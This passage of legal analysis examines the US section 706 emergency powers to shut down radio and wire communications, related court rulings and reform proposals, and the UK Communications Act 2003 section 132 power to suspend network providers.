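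On 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, President Joe Biden cancelled most of that order but kept section 6, in the White House's *Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025). Two months later, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), Trump ordered a review of national continuity policies, including Executive Order 13618. His national security adviser had 180 days, until September 2025, to recommend changes.

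The delegation still appears to be in force. An official copy of the U.S. Code, which the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026, lists it in the notes to section 706, and there is no sign that the review led to its removal. The Code can lag behind new executive orders, so the listing is good evidence but not proof.

OSTP's own rules are a less reliable guide. eCFR's *National Security and Emergency Preparedness Planning and Execution* (1990) still cites the 1984 order that Obama revoked. Under these rules, the OSTP director is the "single point of authority" for the section 706 powers, subject to general policy direction from the national security adviser, and has delegated responsibility for the private sector to the FCC chairman. Between 2012 and 2020 the director had no standing delegation to pass on, although the rules still described one. It is unclear whether the FCC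 chairman's role revived when Trump restored the delegation, so a carrier that received a closure order from the chairman would have some reason to question whether it was authorised.

The rules mainly cover keeping networks running and repairing them after an attack on the country. For further guidance, they refer officials to a telecommunications annex in "Federal Emergency Plan D", which is classified, so part of the procedure may not be public.

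### A flood, a ground station and an exchange

A peacetime disaster shows how the two closure powers differ. Suppose a river floods a town that has a satellite ground station, which communicates by radio, and a fibre exchange, where several cables meet. The President proclaims a disaster and wants to close both.

The President could close the ground station. Section 706 does not define "disaster", but a federal law on emergency preparedness counts a flood as a natural disaster for its own purposes, and few people would dispute that a flood is a disaster. The dish and its transmitter make up a station for radio communication. The President would also have to deem the closure necessary for national security or defence, and a flood does not automatically make it necessary. Interference with the radios of military rescue helicopters might be a good enough reason, and nobody else would have to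 agree. The President could then shut the station, have the dish removed or let the Army run it. Section 706 would clearly entitle the owner to payment only if the Army ran it.

The fibre exchange would stay open, because a flood is neither a war nor a threat of war. Under section 706, the President could not take over the exchange, suspend the FCC's rules for it, or use subsection (a) to give rescuers' calls priority. The eCFR lists a separate disaster power, but it is for setting up temporary communications for state and local officials, not for closing existing networks.

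Either site could contain both radio and wire equipment. A short cable from the ground station's dish to its control room is probably incidental to radio transmission, so an order closing the station would also cover the cable. If the exchange had a microwave mast on its roof, the President could close the mast and leave the exchange's cables working.

It would be much harder to argue that the whole exchange is incidental to the dish just because it carries the dish's traffic. Most radio traffic eventually reaches a cable, so the same argument would put nearly every exchange in the country under the radio power, and Congress would not have needed to add subsection (d) in 1942. The Justice Department also treated radio and cable as separate in an opinion written during the national emergency of 1941. It found no emergency power over cables in the Act to match the one over radio, though it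 thought the President might have such a power under the Constitution.

An official who relied on OSTP's rules could still reach the wrong answer about the exchange. The rules define a "wartime emergency" as any crisis that permits the use of section 706. A disaster permits the use of subsection (c), so a proclaimed flood would count as a wartime emergency. Another passage in the eCFR describes section 706 as letting the President suspend all rules on telecommunications facilities, "public or private", in a wartime emergency. Together, the two passages seem to let the President suspend the rules on wire facilities during a flood. The statute does not allow this, and it overrides OSTP's rules.

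## Legal limits on section 706 and the internet shutdown debate since 1952

Section 706 leaves the decision to close a network almost entirely to the President's judgement, so most of the limits on it come from the Constitution, later statutes and court rulings about other emergencies.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. He relied on his powers under the Constitution, not on a statute. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to seize the mills.

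Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in his concurring opinion. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the action falls in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends heavily on circumstances.
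- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can then uphold it only if the Constitution takes the matter out of Congress's hands.

A President who proclaims a war and then closes a cable station is in the strongest of Jackson's three categories, because section 706(d) expressly authorises the closure. *Not Like an Egyptian*, a student note published in the Texas Law Review in 2011, applies this reasoning to the internet and concludes that a President would lack only a proclamation. But it leaves out Jackson's other two categories, and it cites the radio subsection as the source of the power over wire communications.

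A President who closed a fibre exchange during a flood would probably be in the weakest category, because Congress allowed disasters to trigger the emergency powers over radio but not those over wire communications. The government could reply that Congress never explained the omission, so the closure belongs in the zone of twilight. The evidence against Truman was clearer, because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when it rewrote labour law in 1947.

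Youngstown also weakens the Justice Department's 1941 suggestion that the President might have constitutional power over cables in an emergency. No statute covered closing cables then, but Congress has since set conditions, and a President who ignored them would have to explain why they did not apply.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when four emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. In September 1978 the Act ended the powers that depended on those emergencies, so a President can no longer rely on Truman's 1950 proclamation. A President who declares a national emergency must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes that supply the powers. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it.

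These rules apply to laws that grant special powers during a national emergency. The radio clause in section 706(c) refers to a "national emergency", so the Act almost certainly governs a radio closure based on one. It probably also governs a closure based on a proclaimed disaster, because the clause's phrase "disaster or other national emergency" treats a disaster as one kind of national emergency.

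The law on wires is less certain. Section 706(d) mentions only a "state or threat of war", so the government could argue that a proclamation of either falls outside the Act. The obvious reply is that a threat of war is also a national emergency, and the radio clause lists it alongside other national emergencies.

Even where the Act applies, it does more to publicize the use of emergency powers than to restrain it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under a single economic statute were still running. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. The President would at least have to name a statute, so the owner of a closed station would know which power he had used.

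### Congress's doubtful power to end a closure

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, as it could under the 1942 wire power. The Supreme Court undermined both provisions in INS v. Chadha (1983). The government had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, and the House of Representatives had overruled that decision by a vote of the House alone. The Court held that when Congress changes people's legal rights, it must pass the measure in both houses and send it to the President to sign or veto.

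A concurrent resolution skips that last step. Within two weeks of Chadha, the Court affirmed a lower-court ruling against a veto of that type, so Congress almost certainly cannot use one to end a wire closure. A defender of the clause could argue that it only limits how long the power lasts and does not veto anything the President has done. The House committee had cited a similar clause in the Lend-Lease Act as a precedent. Franklin Roosevelt signed that Act in 1941 but privately told Jackson, then his Attorney General, that he thought the clause was unconstitutional.

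In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, to end an emergency, but it did not make the same change to section 706. Congress could still pass a new law ending a wire closure, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. The Communications Act has a clause that preserves the rest of the Act if one part is invalid, so the wire power would probably survive. Chadha therefore leaves the President with a stronger power than Congress meant to grant in 1942.

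### Free speech

The First Amendment applies to section 706, but how much it would protect a network depends on why the President closed it. If the President closed a station because of what it had broadcast, a court would presume the order invalid. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court said officials could block publication in advance only in exceptional cases, such as reports of when troopships would sail in wartime.

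A threat to close a network could also be unconstitutional. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. The ruling would help broadcasters if a President warned mobile companies to drop "negative news", the scenario that worries Joyce.

A President who cut off a network to stop an attack would have a better case, because the order would not depend on what anyone had said. Courts generally uphold such a measure if it serves an important government interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used that test to uphold a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the app had about 170 million American users.

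The TikTok ruling shows how readily the Supreme Court defers to the government on national security, but in that case Congress had named the app in the law and allowed 270 days for a sale. Section 706, by contrast, does not require a President to give notice or to keep a shutdown as small as possible. An order that took a whole region offline to stop one attacker would be hard to defend if cutting a few links would have worked.

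### The 2026 tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who has declared a national emergency "regulate" the importation of foreign property. President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

All six justices in the majority agreed on what the text means. The Act lists nine things a President may do, and imposing a tax is not one of them. When Congress grants power over tariffs in other laws, it does so expressly. The majority also treated the fact that no President had ever found this power in the Act as strong evidence that the Act did not grant it.

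Three of the six, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. They rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in Youngstown that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A majority of the Court had already rejected such an exception in Biden v. Nebraska (2023), a case about student debt. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

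The ruling makes ambitious readings of section 706 riskier but leaves the core of the power alone. Congress expressly let the President close a "facility or station for wire communication", so an order to close a telephone exchange in wartime does not depend on a vague verb. An order closing cables under the radio clause would be much harder to defend, because Congress dealt with cables separately and on stricter terms. A nationwide internet shutdown would also invite the major questions argument, because it would be unprecedented and have huge consequences.

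The comparison has limits. Taxation belongs to Congress, and the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, but a President defending a wartime closure could also rely on the role of commander-in-chief. The justices decided what an emergency declaration allows a President to do, not whether the emergency was real, so a proclaimed threat of war would be no easier to challenge after the ruling.

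### The "kill switch" argument of 2010

The modern argument about section 706 began with attempts to replace it. In 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe proposed letting the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). Critics called this an internet "kill switch", and the bill never left committee. In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the President order emergency measures to protect critical infrastructure from a cyber attack. Critics called this bill a kill switch too.

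The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) doubted that the emergency provisions were needed. In *Statement for the Record*, Reitinger (2010) told the senators for the department that section 706 and other laws already dealt with presidential emergency powers. He recommended adjusting those laws instead of passing an overlapping one. Nextgov's headline, *DHS: President has adequate authority to handle cyber emergencies* (2010), makes his position sound firmer than it was.

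The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-1103* shows that little legal work had been done on whether section 706 covered an attack short of war or the threat of war. Collins asked whether any departmental research, FCC opinion or court decision showed that it did, and Philip Reitinger named none. He called the section "hoary" and admitted that many legal questions had no answer. Collins said it was "foolhardy" to rely on a law from the Second World War. Lieberman called the President's authority "at best unclear" and said he could find no power in the old law to order a security patch for the electricity grid.

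Eight days later the sponsors described section 706 quite differently. Their fact sheet, *Myth vs. Reality* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010), called it "nearly unchecked authority" and argued that the new bill would make a President far less likely to use it. Lieberman repeated the point the next day in his statement on *S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*. He said that if a kill switch was technically feasible, "the President already has that authority," and that section 706 "arguably" let a President shut down much of the country's communications.

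Opderbeck finds the change of argument surprising, but quotes a committee report that partly reconciles the two positions. The committee thought a President could use section 706 to shut down a whole network, but was not sure that a President could order a narrower step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or give orders to an electricity company. Lieberman compared the existing power to a sledgehammer and his own bill to a scalpel.

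Although these statements are good evidence of what officials assumed, they are poor evidence of what the law allows. The sponsors had a reason to describe the existing power as vast, since that made their bill look like a restraint. Alan Paller, a security researcher who supported the bill, made the same argument in Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010), but he described the trigger as a "national security emergency", which is not enough to invoke the power over wire communications.

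The sponsors tightened their bill. In *Opening Statement for Chairman Joseph Lieberman*, Lieberman (2010) had said emergency measures would expire after 30 days unless the President extended them. An amended version required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2010), a civil liberties group, wrote that the amendment improved the bill in several respects, and SC Magazine reported that the committee approved it unanimously.

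The amendment did not answer a more basic objection. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, pointed out that the bill did "nothing to curb the President's Section 706 authority". A President would have gained the bill's narrower powers and kept the broader ones in section 706. The sponsors could only predict that future presidents would choose the narrower powers.

In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off the country's internet during mass protests. eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011) reported that the three senators called this "totally wrong" while planning to reintroduce their own bill. Free Press (2011), a campaign group, objected that the bill still defined an emergency vaguely and lacked effective checks. By 2012 Lieberman and Collins were backing a bill with no express emergency power for the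 President. Opponents had defeated the proposed power, but section 706 stayed in force without any of the limits the senators had offered.

### Cutting mobile service without section 706

Federal officials already had a procedure for cutting off mobile phones while Congress argued about the internet. They drew up Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) after the London bombings of July 2005, when authorities in New York cut mobile service in road tunnels, fearing that someone would use a phone to set off a bomb. An official review, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, describes a "shutdown and restoration process" for wireless networks. A shutdown can cover one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. State or federal homeland security officials make the request, and a federal coordinating centre asks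 a set of questions to check the request before contacting the carriers.

Midpage (2015), a legal research service, describes these shutdowns as voluntary. If so, the government does not need section 706 as long as the carriers cooperate. If a carrier refused, the radio power would be the obvious way to compel it, but the President would first have to issue a proclamation.

In August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, switched off the underground mobile equipment in its downtown stations for about three hours when protesters planned to disrupt them after a BART police officer shot and killed a man. Passengers lost service whether or not they were protesting. BART controlled the equipment's power supply, so it did not need the President, the FCC or the phone companies to act.

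The FCC asked for public comments on such shutdowns in 2012 but never adopted a rule. A 2013 California law generally requires officials to get a court order first, except in extreme emergencies. No court appears to have ruled on whether BART violated the First Amendment.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked DHS for the text of SOP 303 in July 2012. DHS released a mostly blacked-out copy. EPIC argued in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that the public should see the procedure because shutting down a network threatens both free speech and public safety. DHS answered that an impostor could use the details to get past its checks and interfere with a shutdown, which might allow a bomb to go off.

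EPIC won in the district court but lost on appeal in February 2015. The appeals court held that DHS could withhold records if releasing them might reasonably endanger someone's life, without identifying that person. The case was about exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, as the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015) explains. The judges did not decide whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful, and their ruling made that harder for others to assess because it let DHS keep most of the procedure secret.

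### Proposals to repeal or narrow section 706

The most drastic proposal was the U.S. Senate's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020), which Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced in September 2020. It would have deleted subsections (c) to (g) of section 706, which include both closing powers. Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie introduced the same bill in the House. BillTrack50 (2020), a legislation tracker, lists the Senate version as dead at the end of that year.

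Representative Anna Eshoo wanted to keep the powers but restrict them. According to her office's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a President could act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, using the least restrictive means. The President would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would lapse 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party. A President could therefore keep a network closed for at most about 60 hours without congressional approval, unless congressional leaders agreed to extend the deadline.

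Under Eshoo's bill, a shutdown would end unless Congress approved it, whereas under current law it continues until someone stops it. The bill would also largely avoid the problem in Chadha, because a President who wanted a shutdown to continue would sign a resolution approving it. Unlike section 706, the bill would compensate customers as well as providers for any shutdown.

Matthew Conaty, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania and a former FCC official, is more concerned about the wartime priority power in section 706(a). In a 2025 article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, he argues that a President could use it to degrade online platforms judged hostile to national defence, or to slow the data centres behind them. He thinks this could do more harm than switching the internet off. Like Joyce, he objects that the Act does not define "war". He adds that the courts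 have been very deferential, and that the meaning of "carrier" has been disputed during the long fight over net neutrality.

Conaty reads the text too broadly. Subsection (a) lets a President give essential messages priority, which may slow other traffic, but that is different from a power to slow down a chosen website. The subsection also applies only to carriers subject to the 1934 Act. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's latest attempt to treat internet providers as common carriers, which makes his reading harder to defend for now.

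He proposes three changes: tying the definition of "war" to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, adding a ban on interference with free speech like the one that already binds the FCC, and giving companies a fast route to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court route is probably the most useful because it would not depend on a President accepting a particular definition of war, and Presidents have often disputed what the War Powers Resolution covers. Conaty told GBH in April 2025 that he knew of no one else seeking reform and that there had been no real re-examination since the kill switch debate, but he overlooked the bills from Paul and Eshoo.

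Joyce's December 2025 commentary in JURIST also calls on Congress to add checks but does not specify them. He wrote it in response to a report about wartime internet shutdowns in Russia, and he cites President Trump's request that the FCC revoke the licences of networks that covered Trump unfavourably. That request concerned the FCC's ordinary licensing powers, so it is better evidence of a motive to misuse section 706 than of any plan to do so. Roosevelt invoked the section's war powers in 1941, so Joyce is mistaken that no President has ever done so.

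| Proposal | When a President could close a network | Role of Congress | Effect on section 706 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberman–Collins bill, as amended in 2010 | Adds emergency measures for listed infrastructure during a cyber attack or imminent threat | Receives notice; must approve extensions past 120 days | None |
| Paul's repeal bill | Never under section 706 | None | Removes both closing powers; keeps wartime priority, the ban on obstruction and the penalties |
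| Eshoo's bill | Imminent and specific threat to life or national security | Receives notice within 12 hours; must approve within a further 48 | Keeps the powers but restricts them |
| Conaty's proposals | No change | No new role | Narrows wartime priority only |

### The case for a fast, broad power

Supporters of a strong emergency power say an attack on computer networks can spread faster than Congress can meet. Laura West, an Army lawyer at US Cyber Command, argues that the country may need to isolate or shut down parts of its own networks during a massive attack, and that existing law is "wholly inadequate" for this. Even Eshoo's office concedes that a President may need such a power one day.

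A separate argument for a broad power is that lawmakers are bad at predicting emergencies. The Lieberman–Collins bill would have covered only systems that officials had already listed, and only if losing them could cause a catastrophe such as mass casualties. It would not have covered an unlisted network used to launch an attack. Section 706(d) covers any wire facility, whether or not anyone identified it beforehand.

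Neither argument is a good defence of section 706 as it stands. West wants new legislation, partly because uncertainty about the old law could delay a response. Lieberman made the same point in 2010 when he said he would hate to have lawyers arguing in front of the President just before an attack. Nor does a fast response require a power of unlimited duration. Under Eshoo's bill, a President could act first and tell Congress afterwards. The main problem would come on the third day, if the threat continued and Congress could not assemble or agree.

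### What no court has decided

No court has ruled on an order closing an American wire facility under section 706. The courts have therefore never decided whether the wire power covers internet equipment or data centres, whether a cyber attack can count as a threat of war, or whether the owner of a closed facility is entitled to payment. They have also not decided whether a judge may reject a proclaimed threat of war as untrue.

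The few related rulings mostly favour the President. Besides the telephone and cable cases of 1919, Conaty cites Bendix Aviation Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission, in which companies objected that the FCC had reassigned radio frequencies for defence without the usual public consultation. The appeals court sided with the FCC in 1959. It relied on the national emergency Truman had proclaimed in 1950, even though the fighting in Korea had stopped in 1953.

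A ruling might also come too late to help. Lower courts found against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled. Importers could at least seek refunds afterwards. A network closure might last only a few days, so it would probably end before any court decided whether it was legal, unless a judge suspended the order at once.

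## Britain's emergency powers over communications and section 132, 1863 to 2025

Section 52 of Britain's Telegraph Act 1863 let a Secretary of State take control of a private telegraph company's messages when, in his opinion, an emergency made this "expedient for the Public Service". Most of the Act is about digging up streets and stringing wires over houses.

The minister could sign a warrant to take over the company's equipment, or leave it in place and have his own people control what was sent. Once the government held the wires, the public could use them only as far as the minister saw fit, according to legalblog.ie's *Telegraph Infrastructure*, an Irish copy of the Act. He could therefore stop public messages on a line without closing it. The Act neither defined an emergency nor mentioned war. In the Irish version a warrant lasts only as long as the emergency, but a later amendment added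 that limit.

The government soon had little need at home for its power to seize telegraphs by warrant, because it came to own most of the network. In 1870 the Post Office, then a government department, took over the inland telegraph companies, and it later ran almost all of the telephone network too. This changed when Parliament privatised British Telecom through the Telecommunications Act 1984, which also repealed all but two minor sections of the *Telegraph Act 1863*.

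Section 94 of the 1984 Act gave ministers a more flexible power over the newly private industry. They could order a telecoms company to do or not do something in the interests of national security or foreign relations. Global Network Initiative's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance* (2017), a guide by Vodafone and the law firm Hogan Lovells, says ministers could reimburse a company's losses with the Treasury's approval. Parliament was supposed to receive a copy of every direction, but the text of section 94 published by GUARDINT shows that ministers could withhold it, and forbid anyone to reveal what had happened, on grounds such as national security.

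GCHQ and MI5, two of Britain's intelligence agencies, used section 94 for years to collect records of phone and internet use in bulk. The government admitted this only in November 2015. Section 94 was also broad enough to cover an order to switch off a network, although its best-known uses were for collecting data.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 repealed section 94, but not immediately, and the Vodafone guide still listed it as in force in May 2017. Its replacement is the national security notice, which can require a telecoms operator to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. According to UK Parliament's *Letter to Peers*, a government letter about these notices, the minister and a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must both approve each one. The operator must generally keep the notice secret. A minister who wanted to make a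 narrow change to one company's network without publicity might therefore prefer a notice to section 132, but could not use one for a threat to public health alone.

### How a minister would use section 132

Before 2003, a company needed a licence to run a telecoms network in Britain. The *Communications Act 2003* abolished most of these licences and let any company provide a network if it followed Ofcom's general conditions. That left no licence for the government to revoke, which is why section 132 refers to a provider's "entitlement" to operate. The section has been fully in force since 29 December 2003, and the grounds for using it have not changed since.

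Suppose police believe terrorists have planted bombs around Manchester and will set them off by mobile phone, so the Home Secretary wants the city's mobile networks switched off. The Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any minister of that rank. In 2011 the press assumed the power would fall to the Culture Secretary, whose department then dealt with Ofcom.

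The Home Secretary needs reasonable grounds for believing that a shutdown is necessary, either for national security or because of "any threat" to public safety or health. The word "any" means that the threat need not be serious, but it is hard to argue that closing a city's phone networks is necessary to deal with a trivial threat.

The Home Secretary then directs Ofcom, which must comply. Ofcom cannot ask for better evidence or refuse because it thinks the Home Secretary is wrong. It decides what to order the provider to do, based on what it considers necessary to carry out the direction. The Home Secretary could leave Ofcom a lot of discretion by directing it to stop mobile calls in central Manchester, or very little by naming the companies and networks.

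Ofcom would write to the mobile operators. Only three have run national networks since Vodafone and Three merged in May 2025, according to Freedom House's *United Kingdom*. Smaller brands rent capacity from those networks, so their customers would lose service too.

Ofcom can suspend a provider's entitlement entirely, suspend it for particular networks, services or facilities, or restrict it "in the respects set out in the direction". A full suspension would stop an operator's service throughout the country. Here Ofcom would more likely suspend the masts serving Manchester, or impose a restriction that left emergency calls working. The *Communications Act 2003* requires each direction to specify the networks, services and facilities it covers. The direction takes effect when Ofcom notifies the provider, unless Ofcom sets a later time, and lasts indefinitely unless it includes a time limit.

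The operators get a hearing only after this, "as soon as practicable". Ofcom must let them comment on the direction's effects and propose "steps for remedying the situation". For example, an operator could offer to block unregistered SIM cards, and Ofcom could then relax its direction. But the minister has already decided whether there are bombs, and Ofcom cannot overrule that decision, so the hearing is not designed for disputing it.

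The clause that lets Ofcom modify a direction cites the wrong subsection when it refers to providers' comments, and nobody has corrected it in more than 20 years. The mistake is harmless, because Ofcom can modify a direction for any reason it considers appropriate. Section 132 also requires Ofcom to revoke a direction when the minister tells it to, but does not expressly let Ofcom revoke one on its own initiative. Section 98, which covers urgent breaches of Ofcom's rules, does give Ofcom that power. A provider that wanted a section 132 direction lifted would therefore have to persuade the minister or a court.

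### Who pays

Ofcom can attach conditions to protect a provider's customers, including a requirement to compensate them for their losses or for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". A Manchester operator could lose its revenue and also have to pay its customers for an outage it did not cause, though Ofcom need not impose such a condition.

Section 132 provides for payments from providers to customers, but does not require the government to pay anyone. It offers companies less than section 94 did, and less than American law, which promises payment when the government uses or controls a network. Some people in the industry thought the government would pay. In *Could the UK Government shut down the web?*, a March 2011 article for The Independent, Harding quotes Peter Gradwell, who ran a business internet provider, asking whether ministers would want to "foot the bill" for switching off a multi-billion-pound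 industry. Harding gives this as one reason to think the safeguards adequate.

A provider could instead rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. It would have to show that the government had struck an unfair balance between the public interest and the provider's losses. That would be difficult after a shutdown of a few hours, but easier after one of several months.

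### What the minister does not need

Section 132 omits several conditions that other emergency laws contain:

- **War or a declared emergency.** Unlike an American President, a British minister has nothing to proclaim.
- **A vote in Parliament.** The minister does not even have to tell Parliament, whereas section 94 required a copy of each direction unless a minister decided to withhold it.
- **A judge's approval.** National security notices need it, but section 132 directions do not.
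- **A time limit.** There is no expiry date, and no date by which anyone must review the direction.
- **Wrongdoing.** Ofcom can suspend a provider that has obeyed every rule.

Section 132 also has no secrecy clause, so a provider could normally tell its customers and the press who had ordered the shutdown. That may be a more practical check on ministers than anything in the section itself.

### Who counts as a provider

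The definitions in section 32 determine which companies a direction can apply to. Parliament and ministers have changed these definitions more than they have changed section 132 itself, so the power has grown without anyone amending it.

A network includes the transmission system and the equipment, software and stored data that its provider uses to carry signals. The transmission system can be a single transmitter. "Signals" include those that pass between machines or control equipment, so a network that only links traffic lights would qualify. The provider does not have to serve the public, so a company that runs a network only for its own offices could receive a direction. If it hires contractors to run the network under its control, the *Communications Act 2003* treats the company, not the contractors, as the provider.

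*The Electronic Communications and Wireless Telegraphy Regulations 2011* extended the definition of a network to elements that are "not active", which probably includes unlit fibre. They also widened the definition of an associated facility. Originally it had to be available for use with a network or service, but since 2011 a "facility, element or service" that only has the potential for such use can count. Its purpose must still be to make a network or service possible, or to enable or support other services that run over it. This is the broadest part of the definitions and the most important for data centres.

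The definition of a communications service changed on 21 December 2020, when the *Communications Act 2003* text of 2017 gave way to the current one. There are now three types:

- internet access;
- "number-based interpersonal communications", which essentially means calls and texts to ordinary phone numbers;
- any other service that consists mainly of conveying signals, such as links between machines.

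The second type leaves out messaging apps that do not connect to the phone network. Apps such as WhatsApp use phone numbers to identify users, but that probably does not bring them within this type. Their owners could argue that they do not fit the third type either, because internet providers do most of the conveying. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument from Google about Gmail in 2019. A minister who wanted to stop a messaging app would therefore have a much stronger case for directing the networks that carry it than for directing the app's owner.

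The exclusion for content services covers only "so much of any service" as supplies or edits material. A cable company that makes its own programmes is still a communications provider when it transmits them. Ofcom could use section 132 to suspend the network that carries the programmes, but not to tell the company what to broadcast.

### Refusing to comply

Section 133 makes it a crime to provide a network, service or facility during a suspension, or in breach of a restriction. The only punishment is a fine, which in England and Wales has no upper limit in either the magistrates' courts or the Crown Court. By contrast, a person who wilfully disobeys an order under section 706 can be imprisoned.

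According to *Powers to require suspension or restriction of a provider’s entitlement*, the official text of sections 132 and 133, a provider owes the duty to comply with conditions for protecting customers to everyone whom a breach might affect. If Ofcom ordered an operator to compensate its customers and the operator refused, a customer who lost money as a result could sue. Someone harmed by a third party who had deliberately induced the breach could also sue. The provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. Ofcom can also enforce the conditions through its ordinary procedures, which allow penalties of up to 10 per cent of turnover.

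Neither section lets officials enter a building and switch off the equipment. If an operator ignored a direction, the government would have to prosecute it, ask a court for an injunction, or find another power. Gradwell thought that many internet providers would be happy to fight the fine in court if crowds were massing in London. Large companies with other business before Ofcom would probably obey the direction before disputing it.

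### What "reasonable grounds" means

The phrase "reasonable grounds for believing" requires the minister to have information that would lead a reasonable person to believe the shutdown necessary, but it does not require proof. Suspicion is not enough, because British statutes use "reasonable grounds for suspecting" for that lower threshold.

Terrorism law shows that reasonable belief is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Since 2011 British ministers have been able to restrict where a terrorism suspect lives and travels. They originally needed a reasonable belief that the person had been involved in terrorism. Parliament raised the standard to the balance of probabilities in 2015 and lowered it to reasonable belief again in 2021.

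The courts once gave such wording almost no effect. In Liversidge v Anderson (1941), a man challenged his wartime detention under a regulation that required the Home Secretary to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the detainee had hostile associations. Most of the judges in the House of Lords held that the minister's honest belief was enough. Lord Atkin dissented, saying that the words required real grounds that a court could examine. Later judges agreed with him, and by 1979 the House of Lords treated the majority's view as a mistake.

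A minister using section 132 today must therefore show the court some evidence, although it can be thin. In Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman (2001), a deportation case, the House of Lords held that ministers need not prove every fact behind a national security judgement to the ordinary civil standard. They can weigh the evidence as a whole and take precautionary action.

In the Manchester case, one bomb with a phone attached and a credible warning of others would probably be enough, but a general fear that protesters might use their phones to organise would not. The minister must also have grounds for believing that the shutdown is necessary. If police knew which phones the bombers had, the minister would struggle to explain why the whole city had to lose service.

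### Challenging a direction

The Global Network Initiative notes that a provider can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition and telecoms disputes. Appealing against Ofcom alone would often be futile, because Ofcom had no choice about whether to act, but the Act also allows an appeal against the minister's direction to Ofcom. Since 2017 the tribunal has reviewed Ofcom's own decisions on the same principles as a judicial review, in which judges ask whether a decision was lawful, rational and fair, not whether they would have made it.

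Customers, newspapers and campaign groups could ask the High Court for a judicial review. The government could apply to show the judge secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer would represent the challenger's interests. Neither an appeal nor a judicial review automatically reopens the network, so the challenger would have to ask for an interim order. Judges are reluctant to grant one against a minister who warns of an imminent attack.

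No court appears to have ruled on a section 132 direction. The closest case concerns section 5 of the same Act, a more general power to direct Ofcom. In September 2017 the Home Secretary directed Ofcom not to lift the licensing requirement for certain commercial devices that route calls through mobile SIM cards. Security officials were concerned that the devices hid callers' identities. Flaux (2020), in *VIP v SSHD*, records that a High Court judge quashed the direction 19 months later, in April 2019. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge, but the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 2023.

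The case shows that judges will examine a minister's direction to Ofcom even when the minister cites national security. But the final ruling came more than five years after the direction, and a company cut off from its customers might fail within weeks.

Providers have a better argument for a prior hearing under another Supreme Court case. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank could challenge the ban in court afterwards, but in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should also have let it respond beforehand, because doing so was practical. By the same reasoning, a provider might be entitled to a hearing before a section 132 direction if there was time for one, which there would not be in the Manchester case.

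### The free-expression test

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires ministers and Ofcom to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, including Article 10, on freedom of expression. A shutdown interferes with that freedom for everyone on the network. To justify a shutdown, the government must show that it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society".

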